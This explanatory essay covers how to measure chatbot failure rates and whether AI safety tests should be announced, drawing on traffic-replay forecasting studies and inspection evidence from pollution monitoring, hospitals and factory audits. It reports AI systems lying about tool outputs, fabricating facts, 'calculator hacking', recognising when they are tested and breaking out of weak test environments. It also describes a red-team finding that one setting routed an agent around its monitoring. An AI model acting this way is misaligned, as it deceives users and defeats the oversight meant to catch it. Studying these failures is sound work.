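Each risky conversation in the sample stands for 5.6 in the full traffic (10,000 divided by 1,800), and each of the others stands for about 121. The tester should find about 90 failures in the risky group, which represent 500 in the full traffic. In the other group the tester will probably find one failure or none, and a single failure adds about 121 to the estimated total. Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from conversations that look safe. Even if none of the 8,200 sampled from that group fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.037% for the group's failure rate, nearly four times the true rate.

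Another model usually sorts the conversations, and it will make mistakes. These do not bias the estimate as long as the tester samples both groups. The tester can count exactly how many conversations are in each group, so a risky conversation in the wrong one still has a known chance of selection. The estimate is biased if the tester skips the group that looks safe, or fills the risky group with hand-picked cases whose chance of selection is unknown. It can also be biased if the tester takes the risky group's share from a rough outside estimate. If that share in the example is really 2% instead of 1%, the overall rate is 0.11%, nearly double. OpenAI warns that even small differences in how it detects rare conversations can change its published shares significantly.

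### Replaying real conversations before release

Production traffic shows how the current model behaves, but developers have to decide whether to release the next one. Deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues tested, gives the unreleased model a sample of conversations that people had with its predecessor.

The tester picks user messages at random from those conversations and keeps each conversation up to that message. The unreleased model then writes the next response, in a setting as close to the real product as the developer can make it. An automated audit searches the new responses for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour, and the tester adds any it finds to the list. The tester then chooses a grader for each kind of failure and uses the rate at which it occurs as a forecast. After release, the tester runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts.

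The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracks 20 categories of failure. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as harassment and help with violent crime, and most of the others involve dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team saw the outcomes. The main forecasts were therefore blind, but the team finished them after users had the model. For the earlier releases, the team applied the method in hindsight.

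The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replays with Challenging Prompts on the disallowed-content categories that both methods cover, counting only cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). In one case that Challenging Prompts got wrong, the real rate of help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the failure rate on the hard prompts more than doubled.

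This is a real advantage, but 13 cases are few, and the 92% depends on which cases are counted. Three of the six that Challenging Prompts got wrong concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not detect any change. Without the extremism cases, replays were right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7. When small changes are counted as well as large ones, replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. This last comparison is closer to what a developer faces before a release, since it can't know in advance which rates will change a lot.

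Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. The team's main hypothesis was that replays would beat a simple forecast that each failure would be exactly as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2. They did not (p = 0.66). Replays were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was no better. They did somewhat better against the rates estimated from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), beating them in six of nine categories. But that calculation includes a correction the team made after seeing the outcomes, so Williams and colleagues don't count it as confirmation. The forecasts registered before release did not clearly beat either the no-change forecast or the Challenging Prompts estimates.

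The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 responses. "No change" is the rate for GPT-5.2.

| Failure | No change | Replay forecast | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
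| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Assuming no change works well when successive models behave alike, as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mostly did. Replays were closer than this assumption in only three of the nine categories that changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but in eight of the eleven that changed more. Replays can also show a developer that a new model will lie about its tools three times as often as the last one, as they did here, which a forecast of no change never can. For deciding on a release, this matters more than the average score. However, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and 12 of the 20 replay forecasts were too low, including 8 of the 11 for disallowed content.

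The paper also reports a strong correlation (0.91 on a logarithmic scale) between predicted and actual rates across 60 comparisons. A forecast of no change would probably correlate strongly too, because some failures are more than a hundred times as common as others in every release.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as the replays predicted. Assuming no change would have been off by a factor of only about three. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found it when they audited a simulated release of that model. Replays can therefore reveal a failure but still badly underestimate how common it will be.

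To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. The model and the users' messages came from the same release, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated setting. The setting explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real one, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the problem was a difference between their software and the live product's, and they have since fixed that difference. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a browser or code repository may have changed since the original conversation. The team had some success using another model to imitate tools' responses.

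All the authors work for OpenAI, which also makes the models, supplied the graders and holds the conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the main analysis. The paper does report results that weaken its case. For instance, the team corrected the old rate of fabricated facts, which it had registered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. This suggests the team is honest, but another developer repeating the study on its own traffic would be much better evidence that the method works.

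### Using public conversations instead

Outside testers rarely have access to production traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors used ChatGPT for free, running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and agreed to the release of anonymised transcripts. The team drew 100,000 conversations at random and had three newer models each rewrite the last response.

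The resulting forecasts were off from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent OpenAI traffic. The forecasts identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to tell whether a new model is slightly safer than the last.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to spot deception. Without it, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

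WildChat might work less well for other companies' models because it consists of old ChatGPT conversations. It also contains little that resembles an agent using tools on a long task. Still, an outsider with a public dataset and a decent grader can estimate the real rate of most of these failures to within a factor of three, which is far more accurate than an uncorrected score on adversarial prompts.

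### What single messages miss

Many tests send the model one message and grade one response. OpenAI's 2025 statement *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but much later in the same conversation it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. A single-message test would pass the model because it would check only the first response.

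OpenAI later built a set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because failures were likely. It reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on them, but did not say whether this counts responses or whole conversations. If each response is acceptable 95% of the time and the responses are independent, a 20-response conversation has a 64% chance of containing at least one failure, compared with 5% if the figure counts whole conversations.

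Long conversations also complicate random sampling. If 990 of 1,000 conversations have two user messages each and the other ten have 200 each, the long ones make up 1% of the conversations but contain about half of the messages. A tester who draws conversations at random and checks only the first response in each will miss any failure that appears later. Williams and colleagues draw user messages instead, so long conversations appear in proportion to their length. This method suits claims about responses, but claims about the share of users or conversations affected need different weights.

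Replays can also miss behavior that develops over a conversation, because the old model wrote all the earlier responses. If a new model would gradually draw a user into dependence over 50 messages, a replay tests only its reply to the last one, after 49 responses from an old model that may have behaved better. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but describe those experiments as preliminary.

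Anthropic gives a different reason to test whole conversations. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company recommends tests with several turns because people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) also points out that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" only means that it scored better on a set of tests someone built.

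A test in which a scripted attacker pushes a little further each time for harmful information won't necessarily show whether safeguards weaken when someone lonely or in distress talks to a chatbot for six hours. To find routine failures, testers need long conversations in which nobody is trying to get around the safeguards, and the obvious way to get them is to sample real traffic at random.

Anthropic also recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test of refusals but be useless to a person in crisis. It wants subject experts to help identify realistic risks and define a good response. It warns that small choices, such as whether a question is multiple-choice and in what order the options appear, can change the results, and it asks testers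 to document their set-up so that others can repeat the test.

These recommendations are good, but a tester could follow them all with invented cases and still not know how often the model fails in ordinary use. Anthropic's three priorities are to define the measurement beforehand, check AI graders against human judgment, and report uncertainty, none of which requires cases from real traffic. Making tests more realistic can also make them less safe. After incidents in its own testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, which makes testing safer but less like the way many people use the product.

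Even a complete conversation may leave out the facts that make a response dangerous. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected financial and health advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had another model rate its safety from 1 to 7. When the grader had no information about the user, the advice averaged about 5, or "safe". When the grader was given a profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with heavy debts and a chronic illness, the same advice scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The exact scores depend on a grader that the team had not formally checked against human experts, but the drop appeared for all three models and both kinds of advice.

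Kempermann and colleagues then added as many as five personal details to each question, choosing either those that users said they would be most likely to mention or those that professionals considered most relevant. A grader who knew the user's full circumstances still scored the models' advice lower. To catch this kind of harm, a tester therefore has to give the grader information that the conversation may never contain.

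## Deciding what to announce before a test

Testers can separately announce or withhold the date, the examiner, the content and the version to be tested. Before a release, developers usually know all four because they arrange the tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI inviting outside experts to test its models, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths likely to be most informative. Examiners, by contrast, often get little notice. The blogger miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that Britain's AI Security Institute got a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch and had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

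### What each piece of notice lets a developer do

A developer that knows the date of a test can tighten its filters or assign extra staff to review flagged chats just for that day. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that if the inspection covers the company as well as the model, a predictable schedule also gives the developer time to curate documents and influence how staff behave. Knowing the date is much less useful to a developer that has already handed over a fixed copy of the model.

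A developer that knows who the examiner is can look up the examiner's earlier tests and predict the next one fairly well. If the examiner uses the live product, the developer may also recognise its accounts or network addresses and treat them differently. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could tag evaluators' traffic so that staff can filter out the alerts a test sets off, but a developer could use the same tag to send evaluators to a safer version of the product. A developer that chooses its own examiner can also choose a lenient one, or ask for a test only when it expects a good result.

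Testers can announce anything from a test's topic to its exact questions. A developer that knows a test will cover suicide can improve how its model responds to suicidal users, which is a desirable result. If it knows the exact questions, it can train the model on those instead. In both cases, the developer has a reason to neglect topics that the tester didn't announce.

Finally, a developer that knows which version the tester will examine can prepare that version specially. It can also neglect versions that it knows nobody will check, such as an older model that business customers still use. The AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. There is nothing wrong with providing an early snapshot, but someone then has to show that the released version behaves the same way.

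### A simple inspection model

Suppose that complying with a safety rule costs a developer 1 a day, perhaps because a stricter filter drives some users away. Each day, an inspector visits with probability p and fines the developer 20 if it is breaking the rule.

If the developer gets no notice, breaking the rule costs it 20p a day on average. Complying costs 1, so it pays to comply once

20p ≥ 1, or p ≥ 5%

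In general, the threshold is the daily cost of complying divided by the fine. If the chance of an inspection on any given day is above that threshold, the developer complies every day, even if the chance is only one in twenty.

If the developer knows the inspection dates, it complies on those days and breaks the rule on all the others. Complying costs 1, while breaking the rule on an inspection day brings a fine of 20 with certainty. The table assumes that the developer complies when the cost of complying equals the expected fine.

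| Daily chance of a visit | Days in compliance, no notice | Days in compliance, with notice | What visits find, no notice | What visits find, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 2% | Violations every time | Full compliance |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | Full compliance | Full compliance |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | Full compliance | Full compliance |

The last column is the same in every row, so a clean record from inspections on known dates is compatible with any behaviour on the other days.

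An inspector who sometimes misses violations has to inspect more often. If a visit detects a violation with probability d, the threshold becomes cost / (fine × d). A test of 500 randomly drawn cases has only a 39% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses, so relying on it would raise the threshold from 5% to about 13%.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a firm that reports a compliance figure in each of 12 rounds and an auditor who checks four of them, picked at random. When the firm could see the schedule, it reported honestly in those four rounds and overstated its figure by five percentage points in the other eight, and the auditor never caught it. An auditor who planned to step up inspections after any suspicious result did no better, because the checks the firm knew about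 never produced one. When the random schedule was private, the auditor caught the firm in all 30 runs, even if the firm tried to guess the four rounds, which it had a 1 in 495 chance of doing correctly. These results follow almost directly from the set-up, and the simulated firm has no costs or fines to weigh, so the study illustrates the logic but isn't evidence of how real companies behave.

### Publishing the odds but not the date

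The developer in the model complies because it knows the chance of a visit is at least 5%. If the inspector keeps that number secret, deterrence depends on what the developer guesses it to be. A tester that wants to deter violations should therefore announce how often it will inspect, but not when.

Publicly committing to an inspection rate also stops the inspector from easing off. If the fine rises to 50, a 2% chance of a visit is enough to deter violations. But if the inspector is free to adjust and visits only while violations are common enough to justify the trouble, the inspection rate drifts down from 5% to 2% and the violation rate does not change. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties" and cites laboratory experiments in which higher punishment did reduce inspection. Offenders in those experiments also responded to penalties more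 than the theory predicts, so larger fines may still be worthwhile.

In Lin, Ding and colleagues' model (*Governing AI Forgetting*, 2026), an auditor checks whether an AI company has removed people's deleted data from a trained model. The auditor always does better overall by announcing beforehand how intensively it will inspect. However, it counts fines as income, and if it cares enough about income and savings, it announces fewer tests and the company deletes less thoroughly. Lin and colleagues present the advantage of announcing as a challenge to unannounced audits, but their auditor chooses only how many tests to run and whether to reveal that number, not when to test. The result therefore supports publishing the intensity of inspection but has no bearing on whether to publish the day.

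### Lazear's case for announcing

When the chance of a visit is only 2%, the average penalty for breaking the rule is 0.4 a day, while the burden of complying is 1. Surprise visits then produce no compliance, while announcing the dates produces compliance on 2% of days. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Lazear (2006) similarly argues that if there are too few traffic police to deter speeding everywhere, announcing where they are at least slows the traffic there. He applies the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning hard should be told exactly what the test requires, while more able students do better with a vaguer standard.

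The argument also applies to what an AI test covers. Suppose a chatbot has 50 possible failures, each of which costs 1 to fix. The tester can check for only one, and the developer pays a penalty of 20 if the chatbot fails. A developer that doesn't know which failure the tester will choose faces an average penalty of 0.4 for each one it leaves unfixed, which is less than the cost of fixing it, so it fixes none. If the developer knows which one will be checked, it fixes only that one.

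The tester can do much better than either by announcing a shortlist. If it names 20 of the 50 failures and says it will check one of them at random, each has a 5% chance of being checked, and the developer has reason to fix all 20. Teachers do this when they say which chapters an exam covers but not which questions are on it. Similarly, an inspector who can manage about two visits in 100 days can announce a 40-day window and give each day in it a 5% chance of a visit, so the developer has reason to comply on all 40 days. Drawing each day separately matters, because a developer that knew there would be exactly two visits could relax after the second.

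Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) develop a theory of this kind for police crackdowns (intermittent periods of intense enforcement) and find support for it in Belgian traffic data. The days within a window must still be random. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, report that US nursing homes ease off after a nominally unannounced inspection and work harder as the next one approaches.

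### Do Lazear's conditions hold for AI developers?

Lazear's case for announcing inspections is strongest when inspections are expensive. Some AI tests are expensive because a team of expert attackers may need several weeks. But a tester could send 3,000 ordinary questions to a released chatbot every week and have people check the flagged answers. For common failures in ordinary conversation, testers can probably run unannounced tests often enough to deter violations, so they don't need to settle for compliance on announced days.

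Lazear's argument also depends on compliance being burdensome compared with the penalty, and this varies between failures. OpenAI's overnight fix for ChatGPT's flattery was easy, but users had come back more often to the flattering version, so a lasting fix might have reduced usage every day. The burden also varies between developers. A large company with its own safety staff resembles Lazear's able student, so a broad standard with unannounced test cases should suit it. A small firm that adapts someone else's model may fix nothing unless the tester tells it exactly what to fix.

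If the penalty is smaller than the cost of complying, even a guaranteed inspection won't change what a developer does, whether or not the inspection is announced. American testing agreements are voluntary, so for many developers the main penalty is probably just bad publicity.

Announcing an AI test can have a more lasting effect than announcing a speed check, because drivers can speed up again once they have passed the police. A developer that retrains its model to treat suicidal users better before an announced test will normally keep the improvement, because it is in the weights. The benefit is temporary if the developer only tightens a filter for the week of the test.

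Economic theory doesn't always favour advance notice of inspections, even as a way to motivate people. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle model an employer who fires a worker caught shirking. Predictable inspections are best when the work mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones are best when it mainly prevents breakdowns. Keeping a chatbot from harming its users mostly means preventing breakdowns, which favours random inspections, although a regulator can't remove a developer as easily as an employer can fire a worker.

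Lazear's argument is hard to apply here mainly because he wants inspections to change behaviour, whereas a safety evaluation also has to measure it. If the chance of a visit is 2%, surprise inspections deter nobody, but every one of them finds a violation, so the inspector learns the truth. Announced inspections gain compliance on the 2% of days when they take place, and so find no violations. A tester who wants to know how a product normally behaves should therefore choose surprise in the same situation where Lazear recommends notice.

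### The case for notice

Testers can see much more when the developer has advance notice. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one setting routed an agent's traffic around the monitoring entirely. METR said that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A surprise visitor with no login and nobody to explain the system would probably have missed them. Charnock and colleagues list what such visits require, including vetting, managed devices, supervision and interviews, which all take time to arrange. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internal workings, which only the developer can provide, to deal with models that recognise when they are being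 tested.

Capability tests benefit most from the developer's help. The AI Security Institute asks for regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the company staff who know the model best, partly to learn which techniques bring out its abilities. A tester who arrives unannounced and uses the wrong prompts or tools may conclude that a model can't do something that a skilled user could quickly get it to do. The institute has also considered doing most of its testing on similar models that are available earlier, which would require the developer's cooperation.

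Predictable standards are also useful. A developer can't design a product to meet a rule it has never seen, and testers can't compare results over time if the rule keeps changing. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery in April 2025, and it might well have built one if it had known that an outside examiner would measure flattery. A tester can publish the failure it will look for, how it will grade responses and the pass mark without publishing the test cases.

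Safety is another reason to prepare. In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems belonging to outside organisations because the barriers around the tests were weak or wrongly set up. The developers had planned those tests, and an outsider who improvised a live test of an AI agent's hacking skills would have even less control over where the agent went. Asking a chatbot ordinary questions about health or money is far less risky.

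Developers may also refuse surprise visits, because these can force them to find staff at short notice or even pause a large training run. A tester who insists on surprise without a legal right of entry may get no access at all. Charnock and colleagues add that surprise helps little when what is being inspected is hard to manipulate beforehand.

Most of these benefits don't depend on the developer knowing the day of the test. A tester can sign the contract, vet its staff, set up the laptops and check the test environment months ahead, then choose the day at random. The unannounced reviews that Charnock and colleagues describe work roughly like this, with the developer knowing the period in which a visit could happen but not the date. Charnock and colleagues prefer to have evaluators on site continuously, which leaves the developer no single day to prepare for. But employees would then know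 who the examiner is, and they may avoid speaking frankly in front of someone they see every day.

### What to announce for each kind of test

Announcing the date of a capability test does little harm. A developer can't easily fake a successful cyberattack and has little reason to try. But it might hide an ability by submitting a weakened model, so the tester should specify the version carefully and ask for a copy without safeguards.

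A behaviour test before release can't be much of a surprise either, because the developer controls access to the model. The tester can still protect the result by keeping the cases secret and having the developer commit to a version before learning which topics the test will cover.

Unannounced tests are most useful, and easiest to arrange, once a product is on sale. The tester can use ordinary accounts, where the law and the developer's terms allow it, and ask the kinds of questions ordinary users ask.

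| | Capability test before release | Behaviour test before release | Check of the released product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Announce it, with enough time to arrange access and a safe environment | Announce it, or a window if access is already in place | Announce how often checks happen, but not the days |
| Examiner | Announce | Announce, but the developer should not choose the examiner | Say which body runs the checks, but hide its accounts and network addresses |
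| Content | Announce the abilities and the danger threshold; withhold the cases | Announce a shortlist of failures and the pass mark; withhold the cases and test some unlisted failures too | Announce the standard; withhold the topics and cases for each check |
| Version | Announce; require the strongest version, with and without safeguards | Announce; fix it before revealing the shortlist | Withhold; choose at random among the versions people use |

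## What announced and surprise inspections have shown in other industries

The best evidence on whether organisations behave well only on a known test day comes from air pollution, hospitals and factories, where researchers have measured what happens when no inspector is present. The results are mixed. American counties have cleaner air on days when they know a monitor will run, but in a nationwide randomised trial in Denmark, surprise hospital inspections uncovered no more problems than announced ones.

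### Air monitors that run every sixth day

American counties must keep particulate matter (fine dust and soot) below national limits. More than 1,200 monitoring sites check this, but many run only one day in six because staff have to collect each filter by hand and send it to a laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1993 that a site costs about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 if it runs daily. The agency publishes the calendar before each year begins, so anyone can look up the days when the one-in-six sites will not run.

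Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to measure air pollution on days when the ground monitors were off. The satellite passes over every site at about 10:30 each morning, whether or not the ground monitor is running. Across 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013, the air was 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days than on monitored days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth, when the monitors ran.

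Few things in nature or business follow a six-day cycle, so this pattern is hard to explain without the monitoring calendar. Zou also looked for the gap where nobody had a reason to create one. Sites with daily monitoring had no gap. Neither did more than 800 sites that measure toxic pollutants, mostly on the same six-day calendar, but have no legal limits to meet. When 490 of the six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared. Pollution rose on what would have been monitoring days and stayed about the same on the others, which suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitoring days and not just postponing it until the next day.

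The gap varied widely. It was over 7% when a county's fine-particle level had been above the annual limit in the previous month, and almost zero when its air had recently been clean. Counties that break the limits face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal highway money, so they had the most to gain from a good reading when they were close to failing.

Zou couldn't directly observe who was cutting back, but some of the evidence points to local governments. Cities were 10% more likely on monitoring days to issue "Action Day" warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers. These plants typically use about 60% of their capacity, so they can move work between days more easily than a power station that runs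 around the clock.

At sites monitored every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant. More frequent checks may therefore achieve much of what surprise checks are meant to achieve, although Zou did find some response at three-day sites far from any daily monitor. Zou doubts that a random schedule would be practical, because filters need planned fieldwork and local governments might learn the dates anyway.

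Governments that run their own air-quality monitors can also switch them off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down when local governments were forecasting bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with this suspicious pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI developer that supplies the logs for an audit of its own product could similarly withhold some, so an auditor should check whether missing logs coincide with known problems.

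A developer could game a known test day more easily than a county can, because it doesn't have to persuade drivers and factories to cut back. The 1.6% figure doesn't carry over to AI evaluations, since the size of the gap depended heavily on the incentives and on how easily local industry could adjust.

Zou's method applies to AI testing better than Zou's numerical result does. An outside tester could send ordinary questions to a released chatbot all year, then compare its failure rate during an announced test with its rate in other weeks. If the failure is rare, this takes thousands of cases in each period, as comparing two models does.

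### Hospitals during surprise visits

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months. They watch how staff wash their hands, handle medicines and write notes. A hospital that does badly can face penalties, lose its accreditation or, in extreme cases, close.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covered admissions to 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 under Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Of the 244,787 patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the 1,462,339 admitted in the three weeks before or after. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the estimated reduction was 0.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22.

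An effect of that size would mean about 290 fewer deaths among patients admitted in inspection weeks, although the interval runs from about 25 to 540. To test whether chance could easily explain the result, the team shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The real dates gave a larger fall in deaths than 99.5% of the shuffles. At major teaching hospitals, mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93%, but that estimate is also imprecise.

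It is not clear what the staff did differently. Infections with *C. difficile*, a common hospital bacterium, and deaths from cardiac arrest in hospital did not fall significantly. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, Harvard Medical School's article on the study, that the improvement did not seem to come from the things inspectors concentrate on, and that it faded soon after they left. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses paid more attention because someone was watching, which is plausible, but nobody measured their attention.

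Once the inspectors arrive, everyone in the hospital knows about the inspection for the rest of the week. If care did improve during that time, the inspectors saw better care than patients normally received, even though the hospital had no chance to prepare. The study compares deaths, not inspection results, so it doesn't measure how much this made the inspectors' reports more favorable.

An evaluator who arrived unannounced at an AI company to watch how staff handle safety incidents would face the same problem, because employees would know about the visit within minutes. A tester who uses a chatbot through an ordinary account can avoid this, since the staff see only another customer.

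### The Danish trial

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct comparison of announced and surprise inspections. All 30 public hospitals in Denmark were invited to take part, and 23 agreed. The researchers randomly assigned 12 to surprise inspections and 11 to announced ones. They expected the surprise inspections to find more failures to meet the national standards.

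The researchers gave every hospital a date for a meeting with its managers, and led all the hospitals to assume that inspectors would come in the two days before it. The inspectors visited the announced group when expected, but surprised the other group by arriving about three months early.

Nine trained inspectors, working in pairs of one doctor and one nurse, judged each department against 113 indicators. These covered organisation, patients' path through the hospital, and safety matters such as identifying patients correctly and giving the right medicines. The researchers assigned dates and teams at random so that a strict pair would not keep inspecting the same group.

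The inspectors made 16,202 usable judgements. Hospitals fell short of full compliance in 4.0% of those made during surprise inspections and 3.5% of those made during announced ones. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 points fewer shortfalls under surprise inspections to 2.5 points more. On six standards critical to patient safety, the difference was 0.8 points. Neither difference was statistically significant.

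This null result comes from a stronger design than any of the other hospital evidence. Ehlers and colleagues planned the trial to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, and the interval rules out an increase that large but not a smaller one. If announced inspections find problems in 3.5% of judgements, a rate as high as 6% for surprise inspections would still be consistent with the trial.

The interval is wide because judgements from the same hospital tend to resemble each other. The published standard error is about 3.3 times what 16,202 independent judgements would have produced, so by the design-effect calculation they provided only as much information as about 1,500 independent ones. Anyone who repeats the trial on AI products will have the same problem, because even thousands of responses will come from only a few products.

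There is also good reason to expect no difference in this trial. Everyone agreed beforehand that the results would stay private and would not affect a hospital's accreditation, so managers who knew the inspectors were coming had no formal incentive to prepare. Danish doctors had been complaining about the time preparation took, and Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that some managers may have decided not to prepare. The researchers heard rumours of this but couldn't confirm them.

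Even outside the trial, Danish inspections carried no formal financial penalty, though the public could read the results online. Hospitals in both groups also performed well, which left few problems for a surprise visit to expose. Seven hospitals declined to take part, probably because their next full inspection was due just after the trial. Those hospitals would have had the most reason to be preparing already.

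Despite these limits, the trial shows that surprise inspections don't automatically reveal more than announced ones, and that announced inspections can work well when little depends on the outcome. Surprise visits were also no more trouble than announced ones. The inspectors reported having enough time, data and staff to talk to, and the hospitals' feedback was positive.

Incentives would explain why Zou's counties reacted to a published calendar while the Danish managers apparently didn't react to a date. The counties stood to lose highway money, and the managers had almost nothing to lose. But the studies also differ in country, industry and outcome, so this explanation remains a guess until someone runs the Danish trial with penalties.

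Australia has nevertheless moved towards giving hospitals less notice. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, the plan for a new Australian study, reports that the country made short-notice assessments compulsory for all hospitals after a trial that began in 2017. Short notice can mean 48 hours. The plan also notes that the Danish researchers did not examine whether unannounced inspections improve a hospital's safety culture, which is one of the main reasons for having them.

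The Danish result applies best to research evaluations of AI that don't affect a product's launch. A developer that takes part out of curiosity has little reason to prepare, so keeping the date secret may gain nothing. The result applies less well to a test that could delay a product, because the developer has far more at stake than the Danish managers had.

A regulator could answer the question for AI with a similar trial. There are too few large developers to divide into two groups, but the regulator could randomise topics instead. It might list 40 kinds of failure, announce a random 20 to each developer, and later test all 40 with unseen cases. Any extra improvement on the announced topics would show how much the advance notice had changed the product. The regulator would have to test again a few months later to see whether the improvement lasted.

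### Who pays the auditor and who rechecks the work

Surprise inspections don't help if the inspector has a reason to lie. Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly environmental audits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and could switch auditors if it disliked the result. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the results of this arrangement and test a way to fix it.

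Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. To find out what they were missing, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges on unannounced visits soon afterward to measure the same pollutants at the same places. These second visits are called back-checks.

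At factories under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% were. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where a factory passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

Working with the state regulator, the researchers changed the audit system for a randomly chosen half of the 473 factories in the study. They assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report contained. They also rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew that 20% would be rechecked, but not which readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

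False reports of compliance fell from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. The table shows how the suspicious cluster of particle readings shrank.

| Factories | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors in the reformed system still reported far more readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) than the engineers found, so some false reporting continued.

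Several audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories.

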